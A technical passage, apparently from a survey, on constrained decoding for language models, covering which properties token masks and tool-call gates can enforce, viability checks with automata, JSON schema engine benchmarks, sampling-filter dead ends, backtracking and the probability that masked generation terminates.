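Non-blocking does not guarantee that the task is ever completed. In the digit list, commas and digits can alternate forever while a valid ending remains reachable. A classical supervisor could not change this by disabling more events, because the plant may do nothing. A decoder, however, draws a token at every step, so a mask can force a token by forbidding all the others.

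### What a mask can permit exactly

A mask is a function $A$ that assigns to every unfinished text $x$ a set $A(x)$ of allowed tokens, which may include the end token $e$. After the first $e$, a run contains only further copies of $e$, so the mask no longer applies. The mask permits a run if every token up to and including the first $e$ is in $A(x)$, where $x$ is the text before that token. In an endless run, every token must meet this condition.

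**The permitted runs always form a safety property.** Any run that the mask does not permit contains a forbidden token at some step. The prefix ending with that token is bad, because the mask permits no run that begins with it. Every excluded run therefore has a bad prefix, as the definition of a safety property requires.

This argument holds whenever $A(x)$ depends only on the text so far and on material fixed before the run, such as a schema or a list of banned strings. The mask need not come from a grammar or even be computable, and it can change as the text grows. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute the allowed names in a program partly from the declarations the model has already written. The allowed names depend on the prefix, but the permitted runs still form a safety property.

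**A mask can permit exactly the runs of any nonempty safety property whose viable prefixes are decidable.** Let $P$ be the property, and call a finite prefix viable for $P$ if at least one run in $P$ begins with it. That run may end or go on forever. Define

$$A(x) = \{\, v \in V : xv \text{ is viable for } P \,\}.$$

We need to check four things.

1. *The mask permits every run in $P$.* Each prefix of such a run is viable, because the run itself is one of its continuations.
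2. *It permits no other run.* A permitted run has only viable prefixes, so it has no bad prefix. Since $P$ is a safety property, a run without a bad prefix belongs to $P$.
3. *The decoder never reaches a dead end in the mask.* If $x$ is viable, some run in $P$ begins with it, and that run's next token is in $A(x)$. The decoder starts from a viable prefix because $P$ is nonempty, and it only ever moves to another one.
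4. *The decoder can compute the mask.* The vocabulary is finite, so it can test each token in turn.

If $P$ is empty, no continuation of even the empty text can satisfy it, so the mask has no tokens to allow. Ligatti and colleagues find the same exception for program monitors. A sound monitor can enforce every computable safety property except the one that every execution violates.

Decidability of the viable prefixes is also necessary for a computable mask with no dead ends. Suppose such a mask permits exactly the runs in $P$. We can then test whether a prefix is viable by checking each of its tokens in order against the mask. If the mask blocks one, no run in $P$ begins with that prefix. If it allows them all, the decoder can always continue, so at least one run in $P$ begins with that prefix. This test always finishes, so the viable prefixes of $P$ are decidable.

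A computable mask without dead ends can exactly enforce a property if and only if it is a nonempty safety property whose set of viable prefixes is decidable. For the ban on a customer's phone number, a prefix is viable if the number does not occur in it, and the mask excludes any token that would complete the number.

These results describe which outputs the mask permits, but a particular model may produce only some of them. For example, if a sampling rule discards all but the forty most probable tokens before the mask applies, the mask may exclude all forty. Step 3 shows only that the full vocabulary always contains an allowed token, which may not be among those forty.

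### Guaranteeing liveness by permitting less

A mask cannot exactly enforce any liveness property except the set of all runs, because that is the only liveness property that is also a safety property. Enforcing it requires no masking. Take the requirement that the run ends, and suppose a mask permits every run that does. For any text $x$ and any ordinary token $v$, the mask must permit the run that consists of $xv$ and the end token, so $v$ must be in $A(x)$. The mask therefore allows every ordinary token at every step, and the decoder may go on forever.

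A developer who wants outputs that end may only need a mask that guarantees every permitted run ends, even if it forbids others that would have ended too. Security researchers have long used this kind of restrictive enforcement. Schneider points out that a mechanism for a stronger policy also enforces every weaker policy that follows from it, but forbids some executions that the weaker policy allows. Hamlen and colleagues give an example for tools that inspect a program before it runs. No such tool can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually halts, but it can accept only programs that halt within 100 steps and reject the rest, including some that would have halted later.

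The same kind of replacement works for masks. "The run ends within $N$ tokens" is a nonempty safety property with decidable viable prefixes, so a mask can enforce it exactly, and every run the mask permits ends. The table gives similar replacements for other requirements that are not safety properties.

| Requirement | What the mask enforces instead | Compliant runs it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | It ends within $N$ tokens | All longer texts |
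| The run ends with a JSON object | It does so within $N$ tokens | All longer objects |
| The text mentions *refund* | It does so within the first $N$ tokens | Texts that mention it only later |
| Every opened tag is closed | Each tag is closed within $k$ tokens | Texts with longer tagged passages |

Restrictive enforcement can guarantee any property that at least one finished text satisfies, because the mask can permit only that text. The result is a canned answer, which corresponds to Schneider's limiting case of a policy that forbids every execution. Showing that some mask can guarantee a requirement is therefore not very informative without also showing how much acceptable output the mask excludes.

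A mask that guarantees termination can permit only finitely many texts. Suppose a mask permits only runs that end, and let $L'$ be the set of texts they produce. The permitted runs are then exactly those that end with a text in $L'$. The runs permitted by any mask form a safety property, and the previous section showed that the runs ending with a text in $L'$ form one only if $L'$ is finite. Because a finite set of texts has a longest member, the mask also limits text length, even if its designer never chose a limit.

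If the language is infinite, there is therefore no most permissive mask of this kind, because some correct output always lies outside $L'$, and adding it gives a more permissive mask that still guarantees termination. By contrast, a safety property with decidable viable prefixes does have a most permissive mask, the exact one. In practice, the loss from excluding correct outputs can be negligible. For example, a limit of 10,000 tokens does not affect an invoice record that takes 300. But when answers vary widely in length, as mathematical proofs do, a limit may exclude every answer the model could have found.

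### Withholding the end token

Most constrained decoders intervene at every step. The least restrictive mask that still prevents wrong texts from counting as finished outputs blocks only the end token, and only until the text passes some check. The check must be decidable, meaning that a program can always complete it and return a yes or no.

If $L$ is the set of texts that pass, the mask permits runs that end with a text in $L$ and runs that never end. These are exactly the runs that satisfy the safety property "if the run ends, its text is in $L$", so the mask enforces partial correctness exactly. The general theorem gives the same result. Every unfinished text is viable for this property, because a run that never ends satisfies it. A text followed by the end token is viable only if the text is in $L$. The decoder can therefore decide viability using only the check on complete texts, without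 looking ahead.

As a result, this mask can use checks that are much stronger than a grammar. A check can add up the items on an invoice and compare the sum with the total, run a generated program on a fixed set of tests with a time limit, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. The decoder never ends on a text that fails the check.

The check does not even have to run at every step. A decoder can draw from the model's unmasked distribution and run the check only when it draws the end token. If the text fails, the decoder discards the end token and draws again from the same distribution. Let $p(e)$ be the end token's probability. The probability that the first ordinary token drawn is $v$ is then

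$$p(v) + p(e)\,p(v) + p(e)^2\,p(v) + \dots = \frac{p(v)}{1-p(e)},$$

which is the masked probability of $v$. Redrawing and masking therefore produce the same distribution, as long as $p(e)$ is less than 1.

The weakness is that the run may never end. Suppose the model writes `{"items":[2,3],"total":6}` and would then stop. This is a complete JSON object, but the total should be 5, so the mask blocks the end token. JSON allows only white space after the closing brace, so the model can only keep adding white space, which cannot correct the total.

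A format that counts only the last line beginning with `Total:` avoids this problem. The model can always write another such line, so every unfinished text can still reach a correct ending. But the run may fail to end if the model keeps repeating its mistake.

With a fixed format, the alternative is to look ahead and block the first token that makes a correct text impossible. For some checks, no algorithm can do this. Suppose a text consists of a program, a separator and a row of tally marks, and is correct if the program halts within as many steps as there are marks. A checker can verify a finished text by running the program for that many steps. But to decide whether the program and separator alone can still become a correct text, it would have to determine whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. A mask can still enforce partial correctness by withholding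 the end token until the text is correct, but no computable mask can permit every correct text and also ensure that every unfinished text can be completed correctly.

### Gates for tool-using agents

When a model works as an agent, its output can send an email or move money. Developers often put a gate between the agent and its tools to inspect each proposed call before it takes effect. In the preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies such gates can enforce. In Ray's framework, a gate can allow a call, block it, or substitute another one. The example policies include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access.

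Ray adopts soundness and transparency as requirements, and transparency must hold at every step. If the proposed calls comply with the policy, the gate may not alter or delay any of them. Ray's main result is that a computable gate can meet both requirements for a nonempty policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can decide which finite histories are still good. Ray also proves a version for gates with memory limited to registers and counters. Allowing the gate to substitute calls or use randomness does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

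This is the same boundary as for masks, by the redrawing argument. If a blocked call leaves no trace and the agent proposes again from the same distribution, the first call that passes has the same distribution as a call sampled under a mask over whole calls.

Ray illustrates what a gate cannot do with the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A transparent gate has to allow a proposed payment at once, because a confirmation could still follow and make the history compliant. The same is true of every later payment, so if the agent keeps proposing payments and never a confirmation, the gate allows them all and the resulting sequence violates the policy. Blocking the first payment would avoid this, but would also interfere with agents that do confirm.

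An edit automaton can enforce the policy by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. Ray notes that this assumes the mechanism can delay actions. It also assumes that the confirmation does not depend on the payment. If the confirmation is a receipt from the recipient's bank, it cannot arrive while the payment is held, so the automaton waits forever.

This argument requires a small change to Ray's definitions, under which a sequence of executed calls is safe if none of its finite prefixes is bad. The payment policy has no bad prefixes, because a confirmation can always come later, so a gate that allows everything would satisfy the definition. Ray's proof that only safety properties are enforceable has the same gap, because it relies on a bad prefix of a sequence that, by construction, has none. Both arguments work if soundness instead requires every infinite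 sequence of executed calls to satisfy the policy itself.

The impossibility applies to exact enforcement. A gate that gives up transparency can require a confirmation immediately after each payment by replacing any other call with a confirmation. This prevents an agent from paying, checking the balance and then confirming, although that sequence is compliant. It also works only if the agent is the one who confirms and it takes another step after paying.

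Ray's theorem also assumes that every call reaches the gate before it takes effect, and that a blocked call has no consequences that matter to the policy. It therefore does not account for delays, retries or anything the agent learns from being blocked. Whenever the policy depends on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information, the theorem assumes that an oracle supplies the correct answer.

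That last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, and Ray's experiments indicate what happens without it. In one, a 3-billion-parameter language model judged the calls of a 7-billion-parameter agent. Successful attacks on the agent fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the gate blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Both models are small, and a stronger judge would probably block fewer harmless calls. But whenever a judge errs, the gate either lets a violation through or blocks a compliant call, so it is no longer both sound and transparent.

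## Keeping every prefix completable and avoiding dead ends

Computing the exact mask requires checking, at every step, whether a partial text can still become a permitted output. An ordinary parser does the easier check of whether the text contains an error so far. The two checks usually agree, but where they differ, a decoder that relies on the parser can produce text that has no valid ending.

Park and colleagues give an example language in which a B-word is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and a C-word is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. A text must alternate the two, starting with a B-word and ending with a C-word, as in `abac`. Most parsers work with a lexer, which groups characters into words and passes each word to the parser once it is complete. Suppose the model writes the token `aba` and then the token `b`. The lexer has passed on only the first B-word, which is a legal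 beginning, so the parser reports no error. But the unfinished second word, `ab`, can only become another B-word, and the grammar requires a C-word there.

A decoder that blocks only tokens that cause an error would now be stuck. Any token starting with `a` would complete the second B-word and trigger the error, and a `c` cannot follow a `b` within a word. The decoder can only add another `b`, which lengthens the unfinished word, so it adds `b`s forever. In other languages, the same mistake leaves no allowed token, which is a dead end. Only a mask that checks that the output can still be completed is non-blocking in the sense of supervisory control.

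*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask so that an ordinary token is allowed if at least one string can complete the text after it. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that this test does not measure how likely the model is to write any of the valid continuations.

### Computing viability

For a finite automaton, a decoder can do all the work before generation starts:

1. Mark the accepting states.
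2. Mark every state with an arrow to a marked state, and repeat until no new state qualifies.
3. Delete the unmarked states and all arrows that lead to them.

A partial text is viable exactly when it leads to a state that has a path to an accepting state. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* calls an automaton a prefix automaton if every reachable state has such a path.

The same procedure computes the combined mask for the earlier pair of rules, where one allows only `ax` and `b` and the other allows only `ay` and `b`. In an automaton that tracks both rules, the state after `a` has no arrows out and isn't accepting. Step 3 deletes that state, so the mask blocks `a` at the start.

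The automaton reads characters, but the model writes tokens. Koo and colleagues therefore add a transducer, an automaton that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Composing the two gives an automaton whose arrows are labelled with tokens, so `,3` becomes a single arrow that covers two steps of the digit-list automaton. The mask allows the tokens on the arrows that leave the current state. This mask is exact only if the decoder deletes useless states after composing the automata, because the vocabulary may be unable to spell some strings. In an example from Koo and colleagues, the format is a hexadecimal number but the tokens cover only the digits 0 to 9. If the format also required a final letter `h`, every string of digits would be viable in characters, but no sequence of tokens could complete it. Most vocabularies include a token for each character, so this problem is more likely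 to arise when an operator bans some tokens.

Koo and colleagues note that the JSON texts that fit a schema form a regular language if the schema limits nesting, so a finite automaton can recognize them. Unlimited nesting needs a pushdown automaton. Its stack can grow without limit, and each stack content makes a different configuration, so the decoder can't mark them one by one. Alpay and Senturk call a configuration live if some further input leads from it to acceptance. A token belongs in the mask if it leads to at least one live configuration. Finding the live configurations is a reachability problem for pushdown systems, which algorithms can solve.

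A decoder can avoid dead ends by deleting every grammar rule that contains an unproductive symbol, which is one that cannot generate any finite string. To find the productive symbols, it first marks those with a rule made only of characters, then repeatedly marks those with a rule made only of characters and marked symbols, until no more can be marked. The stack of a top-down parser lists the symbols that the text still has to supply. If each of them can generate a finite string, supplying those strings in order completes the text.

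Recursive schemas show why this cleaning matters. If a schema requires every record to have a field `next` whose value is another record of the same kind, no finite record satisfies it. A parser that only checks for errors would still accept `{"next":{"next":{` and any longer text of this form. The productivity check finds the problem before the model generates any text.

Alpay and Senturk also prove that the mask depends only on the language and not on how its grammar is written, though the work needed to compute it can depend on the grammar. They compare two grammars for the set of all strings of `a` and `b`. One adds a letter at a time, and the other builds strings by joining two shorter ones in every possible way. If an engine stores every parse, its work per token stays constant for the first grammar and grows with the square of the text's length for the second, even though the correct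 mask always allows everything.

To save time, Park and colleagues sort the possible continuations before generation. They remove the stack from the pushdown automaton, which leaves a finite automaton that accepts every valid continuation but also some invalid ones. Any continuation it rejects is invalid whatever the stack contains, so the decoder can block it without checking the stack. A continuation that is valid with an empty stack is valid with any stack. The decoder needs to check the stack at run time only for the remaining continuations. For example, the token `]]` closes two lists at once, so whether it is allowed depends on how many are open.

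### When no algorithm can decide

In the example of a program followed by tally marks, the rule was easy to check on finished texts, but its viable prefixes were undecidable. The same problem arises more naturally when a developer combines two context-free grammars. A parser can check a finished text against each grammar in turn, but by a standard theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of grammars, whether any text satisfies both. Constraints on programs have the same problem. *ChopChop* notes that whether a set of possible programs contains one that satisfies a constraint is undecidable in general, even when the constraint is decidable for each program.

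A decoder for such a rule has to approximate. One option is a mask that keeps every viable prefix and some others. This loses no correct output, but some runs reach text that no continuation can make valid. As long as the decoder checks the complete text before allowing the end token, those runs fail rather than produce wrong outputs. If the decoder uses the same loose test for the end token, wrong outputs get through as well.

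The other option is to allow too little. This excludes some correct outputs, but it prevents dead ends if the designer chooses a smaller language whose viable prefixes are decidable and uses the exact mask for that language. The parser in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) has the required property, because every state it can reach extends to a valid program. Blocking individual tokens by a rule of thumb is riskier because the blocked token may have been the only way to continue. Park and colleagues found that SynCode, another decoding tool, sometimes masked valid tokens. They suspect the cause is its lookahead, which stops after a fixed number of grammar symbols.

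Dead ends and similar failures often occur even when a language's viable prefixes are easy to compute, because a step between the grammar and the sampled token goes wrong.

### Tokens that cross grammar symbols

The simplest way to handle a token that covers several grammar symbols is to forbid it. If the vocabulary contains every single character, this creates no dead ends, because the model can spell any text in smaller pieces. But it changes which text the model prefers. Koo and colleagues illustrate this with two function calls, each of which the model can write in two ways:

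| Text | Tokens | Score | Does a token cross symbols? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `foo(123)` | `fo`, `o(1`, `2`, `3)` | 0.4 | yes |
| `bar(456)` | `bar`, `(`, `456`, `)` | 0.3 | no |
| `foo(123)` | `foo`, `(`, `123`, `)` | 0.2 | no |
| `bar(456)` | `ba`, `r(4`, `5`, `6)` | 0.1 | yes |

With all four available, `foo(123)` is the better output. If the decoder forbids tokens that cross symbols, `bar(456)` wins.

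The lexer can also draw the boundaries in the wrong place. Lexers usually take the longest word they can find, so they read the end of Java's `List<List<T>>` as the shift operator `>>`, but the parser needs two separate brackets. Park and colleagues say their tool does not support such cases. A space between the brackets should avoid the problem, so the text still has a valid ending, but the mask blocks the way most Java programmers would write it.

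Engines have also failed outright on grammars of realistic size. When Park and colleagues tested XGrammar, a widely used engine, on simplified grammars for Java, Python and Go, it could not compile the Java grammar and either looped forever or crashed on the other two. XGrammar has changed a good deal since then.

### Schema features that engines only partly support

A developer who supplies a JSON schema relies on the engine to translate every keyword in it into a constraint. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested how well engines do this, using almost 10,000 schemas from real software. They say that an engine truly covers a schema if it permits all compliant outputs and no others, which is exact enforcement. A schema can have infinitely many compliant outputs, so they could not measure this directly. Instead, they counted the schemas that each engine accepted without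 an error, and those for which a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, then produced a compliant output in one run.

They also ran the engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features and includes valid and invalid examples. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid example and under-constrained if it permits an invalid one. The table's first two columns of figures cover 1,240 difficult schemas from GitHub. The other three cover the test suite, and each gives the number of categories with at least one failure of a given type.

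| Engine | Schemas accepted | Compliant output | Compile error | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 3 | 5 | 38 |

Without any constraint, the model complied with 13% of these schemas. Loose masks explain only part of the gap between the first two columns, because Geng and colleagues also counted a run as a failure if compiling or generating took more than 40 seconds. These timeouts explain much of Outlines' result. The last three columns show a difference in design between Guidance, which mostly refused schemas it could not enforce, and XGrammar, which accepted nearly everything and enforced less. The two commercial services were more cautious. Google's Gemini supported less than 1% of the difficult schemas, and OpenAI's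 service accepted 9%, all of which led to compliant outputs.

These figures describe engine versions from early 2025. More recent tests find smaller gaps. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used `format`, `multipleOf` or `uniqueItems`, which this version did not support. On the 798, constrained decoding raised the schema-compliance score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 92.1% to 95.2%. Truncation can explain little of the remaining shortfall, because a truncated JSON object does not parse, and only 0.2% of the constrained outputs failed to parse. Most of the failures were probably complete JSON texts that broke a rule the mask did not enforce.

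*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only a subset of JSON Schema. On a 369-field schema for company filings, none of the outputs in these modes was valid. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that how strictly commercial services enforce a schema varies by vendor and version, so a test result may not hold after an update.

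An engine that ignores a schema keyword uses a mask for a larger language, which causes wrong outputs but not, by itself, dead ends. A dead end can occur when the application adds its own final check. Suppose the schema requires all items of a list to be different, the engine ignores this rule, and the model writes `["a","a"]`. If a validator withholds the end token until the text complies, and the grammar allows nothing after the closing bracket, no token is left. An engine can also cause a dead end by enforcing each keyword separately. If a list must contain at least three different items and the only permitted values are `"a"` and `"b"`, no single rule causes a dead end, but together they prevent the list from closing or continuing after `["a","b"`.

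### Filters that remove every allowed token

Most decoders sample from a truncated next-token distribution. A top-k filter keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and a top-p filter keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If the filter runs before the mask, it may remove every token the mask allows.

In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) work through an example with GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than current ones. They prompt it for a real number between 0 and 1. The mask allows `0.` followed by digits, each a separate token, and allows the end token after any digit. Before the mask applies, a top-k filter keeps only the 200 most probable of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens.

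After `0.`, all ten digits pass the filter, so the model may write any of them. The next step depends on which digit it chose:

- After `0.1` to `0.5`, the end token is among the 200, but no digit is. The end token is the only option left, and the run ends properly.
- After `0.0` and `0.6` to `0.9`, neither the end token nor any digit is among the 200. The decoder has no token to draw.

GPT-2 chooses a digit from 1 to 5 with a total probability of about 0.566, so a run ends properly with that probability and reaches a dead end with the remaining 0.434. No run goes on forever. The grammar does not cause the dead end, since `0.7` is a viable prefix and even a complete, permitted number. The dead end depends on the model's probabilities and the prompt, so analysing the grammar would never reveal it.

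The simplest remedy is to apply the mask before the filter. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if the mask allows any tokens, the filter can keep at least one. This order also makes `0.7` possible again. But the decoder may then have to draw a token to which the model gave a very low probability. Methods that convert only the top few tokens to text and discard the invalid ones cannot do this, and Koo and colleagues expect them to have trouble when a constraint requires an improbable token.

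Iturbide and colleagues also asked four Qwen3 models, open models from 2025 with 4 or 30 billion parameters, for numbers in scientific notation. Under the recommended settings, which include a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8, one of the larger models could produce fewer than 100 different outputs. The end token usually had a very low score, so these two filters removed it at most steps. Without the end token, a run may continue long after the number is complete.

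### Recording dead ends and backing up

If the filter has to come first, the decoder can use the dead ends it reaches to avoid repeating them. Iturbide and colleagues propose keeping a table of blocked tokens, where each entry bars a specific token from following a specific text. The table starts empty and carries over from one run to the next.

1. The decoder samples as usual, but skips tokens that the table blocks after the current text.
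2. If it draws the end token, it returns the text.
3. If no token is left, it removes the last token from the text, records that token as blocked at this point, and continues from the shorter text.
4. If no token is left and the text is already empty, it reports failure.

In the GPT-2 example, when the decoder reaches `0.7`, it goes back to `0.`, blocks the `7` there, and draws another digit. Once the table contains all five fatal digits, the decoder no longer reaches a dead end.

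Blocking a token can create a new dead end one step earlier. Suppose only `a` can follow `a`, and nothing can follow `aa`. Blocking the second `a` leaves the text `a` without a continuation, so the decoder has to block the first `a` too. Repeating this repair leads towards a fixpoint, a table to which another round would add nothing. Iturbide and colleagues prove that at the fixpoint the probability of a dead end is either 0 or 1. They also prove that the repair keeps every output that was possible before, because it never blocks a token on the way to a finished text. So if the decoder could finish at least one text before the repair, the probability of a dead end at the fixpoint is 0.

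The fixpoint doesn't rule out infinite runs, since a decoder that can always add another digit never triggers the repair. The procedure also doesn't restore outputs that the filter had made impossible, so GPT-2 still can't generate `0.7`. The table is specific to the prompt, because a different prompt changes which tokens pass the filter.

Backing up to repair a dead end changes how often the remaining outputs appear. Suppose the model starts with `x` or `y` equally often, and nine in ten runs that start with `x` later hit a dead end, while runs that start with `y` never do. Among runs that succeed without a repair, only one in eleven starts with `x`. With repairs, half of all runs start with `x`, because the decoder backs up only as far as it must and keeps the `x`.

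*AdapTrack* (2025) addresses this distortion by going back further. In its example, a code model assigns 60.46% probability to `matrix` as the start of a function name, but then 99.59% to continuing it as `matrix_rank`, which is invalid. A plain mask would keep `matrix` and force an unlikely ending. Once the decoder accounts for the invalid continuation, the probability of `matrix` drops to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore decides at random whether to keep `matrix`, and usually returns to the start of the name and chooses something else.

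### Backtracking and streaming

Backtracking requires that no person or program has acted on the tokens the decoder removes. If an application streams its output and the decoder backs up from `0.7` to `0.`, the user has already seen the 7. A user interface could erase it, but a program that has parsed the digit and passed it on may have no way to undo this.

Redrawing a token before releasing it causes no such problem. ChopChop, for example, checks at each step whether the text can still satisfy the constraint, and tries another token if it can't. If the check is exact, the decoder never has to remove an earlier token.

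When dead ends show up quickly, a decoder can stream its output with a short delay and still backtrack. In the GPT-2 example, the decoder discovers the problem as soon as it computes the probabilities after the digit, so holding back one token is enough. After `aa`, it needs to take back two tokens. In general, no fixed delay is enough, because a token can make a dead end unavoidable many steps before the decoder reaches it. An application that must never retract output then has to wait for the end token before releasing any.

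Engines already need some ability to go back for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Koo and colleagues point out that the constraint must therefore be rewindable, and that storing the history of the checker's states is enough. The decoder can hide the rewinding from users by withholding tokens until the main model accepts them.

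Released text can also become a problem when the grammar changes. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies decoders that receive new grammar rules after processing part of the output under an earlier grammar. If the new rules only add permitted outputs, the text so far can still be completed. If they also remove some, the text may have no valid completion, and a decoder that has already released it cannot take it back.

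## Whether masked generation ever ends

A mask that keeps exactly the viable prefixes prevents dead ends, but a run that can always end may still go on forever. If a decoder uses such a mask, samples at random from the masked distribution and has no token limit, the claim that its runs end could mean three different things.

The strongest claim is that a run must end because the mask permits no endless ones. This can hold only if the mask permits finitely many texts. A weaker claim is that a run ends with probability one. For example, tossing a fair coin until it lands heads ends with probability one, although no rule excludes tails forever. Ending with probability one is the best guarantee available for a mask that permits every text in an infinite language. The third claim is that a run ends within an acceptable time. This doesn't follow from the second claim, because a process that ends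 with probability one can still take a billion steps on average.

To find the probability that a run never ends, we can calculate the probability that it is still going after $n$ steps and see what happens as $n$ grows. We can't find it by adding up the probabilities of individual endless runs, because each of these may be zero even when an endless run is possible. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coin tossed forever, where each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, yet one of them is certain to occur.

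### The chance of ending at each step

Let $h(t)$ be the probability that the decoder draws the end token at step $t$, given that it has not drawn it earlier. Statisticians call this the hazard. The probability that the run is still going after $n$ steps is

$$S(n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr),$$

and the probability that it never ends is the limit of $S(n)$. In a real model, the chance of ending depends on the text so far, so $h(t)$ is an average over all texts that are still unfinished at step $t$, weighted by their probabilities.

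If the hazard is always 0.001, then $S(n) = 0.999^n$, which goes to zero, so the run ends with probability one. But $0.999^{1000}$ is about 0.37, so about 37% of runs continue past 1,000 tokens.

Now suppose that $h(t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, starting from $t = 1$. The run has a 25% chance of ending at the first step, 11% at the second and about 6% at the third. Each factor of the product can be rewritten as

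$$1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1},$$

and almost everything cancels when we multiply, which leaves

$$S(n) = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}.$$

The probability that a run is still going falls towards one half but never below it. Half of all runs therefore never end, and most of the others end early. A run that has lasted 98 steps has a 99% chance of never ending.

The hazard $1/(t+1)$ lies between these two cases. Here $S(n) = 1/(n+1)$, so the run ends with probability one, and only about one run in a thousand passes 1,000 tokens. But the few long runs are so long that the average length is infinite.

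| Hazard at step $t$ | Still running after 1,000 tokens | Never ends | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0% | 1,000 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 0.1% | 0% | infinite |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 50% | 50% | infinite |

A run ends with probability one exactly when the hazards add up to infinity or one of them equals 1, a rule that Du and colleagues credit to Meister and colleagues. The inequality $1 - h \le e^{-h}$ implies that $S(n)$ is at most $e^{-(h(1)+\dots+h(n))}$, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than one half. A run that reaches this step has less than an even chance of ever ending, and it reaches the step with positive probability unless an earlier hazard was 1.

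A positive chance of ending at every step does not guarantee that generation ends. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model that updates an internal state after each token. Its end-token probability is always positive but shrinks exponentially, so only about 70% of its runs end.

While the text is incomplete, the mask blocks the end token, so the hazard is zero. Once the text is complete, the mask can only raise the end token's probability, because it removes other tokens. In the digit list, the end token has probability 1 after the closing bracket, so whether generation ends depends only on whether the decoder ever draws that bracket.

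### Formats that a finite automaton can check

For many formats, two conditions ensure that the run ends with probability one:

- Every token the mask allows has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ after masking, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive number.
- Every text the mask permits can be completed with at most $D$ further tokens.

At any point in the run, the decoder could draw the tokens of a shortest completion and then the end token. That takes at most $D+1$ steps, each with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. So whatever the text is, the run ends within the next $D+1$ steps with a probability of at least $\varepsilon^{D+1}$. Divide the run into blocks of $D+1$ steps. The probability that it survives $k$ blocks is at most

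$$\left(1 - \varepsilon^{D+1}\right)^k,$$

which goes to zero as $k$ grows. The same argument shows that the average length is at most $(D+1)/\varepsilon^{D+1}$ tokens.

If the mask comes from a finite automaton without useless states, the second condition holds. A shortest path to an accepting state never repeats a state, so $D$ is smaller than the number of states.

The first condition depends on the model. Du and colleagues prove that a Transformer, the network behind most current language models, ends with probability one when it generates without a mask. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its internal values stay within a fixed range however long the text is. Its logits therefore do too, so softmax gives every token, including the end token, a probability above some fixed floor. Masking can only raise the probabilities of the tokens that remain, so the floor still applies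 to them and can serve as $\varepsilon$. A Transformer with a mask from a finite automaton therefore ends with probability one, as long as the decoder samples from the whole masked distribution.

This result is a poor guide to how long a run takes. In the digit list, $D$ is 3, because the empty text needs an opening bracket, a digit and a closing bracket. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the average length is 400 million tokens. The real average could be far lower. If the masked probabilities from the earlier table applied after every digit, the closing bracket would have a one-in-three chance each time, and the lists would average three digits. But a model that gave the closing bracket a probability of one in a billion would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, and its lists would average about a billion digits.

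The second condition also explains why the mask has to look ahead. Du and colleagues describe a two-letter model that writes `a` with probability 0.7, ends with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes `b`, after which it can only write more `b`s. Only a third of its runs end. If a mask forbids `b`, the probabilities become 0.875 for `a` and 0.125 for the end token, and generation ends with probability one.

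### Recursion

When a format allows unlimited nesting, there may be no fixed $D$. Arithmetic expressions with the operator in front are an example. An expression is either `1` or a `+` followed by two expressions, so `+ 1 1` means 1 + 1. The decoder starts with one pending expression. A `+` turns one pending expression into two, and a `1` completes one. When none is pending, the mask allows only the end token. Every prefix is viable, because the decoder can always finish by writing a `1` for each pending expression.

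Suppose the model writes `+` with probability 0.6 and `1` with probability 0.4. Let $q$ be the probability that one pending expression is eventually finished. It may close at once, or it may become two expressions that must both finish, so

$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, 2/3 and 1. The correct one is the limit of the probability that an expression finishes within a given depth of nesting, as that depth grows. The probability is 0.4 at depth one. Putting 0.4 into the right-hand side gives 0.496 for depth two, and repeating the step gives 0.548 for depth three and 0.580 for depth four. These values keep rising but can't pass 2/3, because any value up to 2/3 gives a result of at most $0.4 + 0.6 \times 4/9 = 2/3$. So $q$ is 2/3, and one run in three never ends.

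Every token in this example has a probability of at least 0.4, so the first condition holds, but the second fails. After four `+` tokens, five expressions are pending and the shortest completion has five tokens. Each further step adds 0.2 pending expressions on average, so the shortest completion of an unfinished run tends to get longer. The theorem about Transformers doesn't apply either, because it requires the end token to be available at every step.

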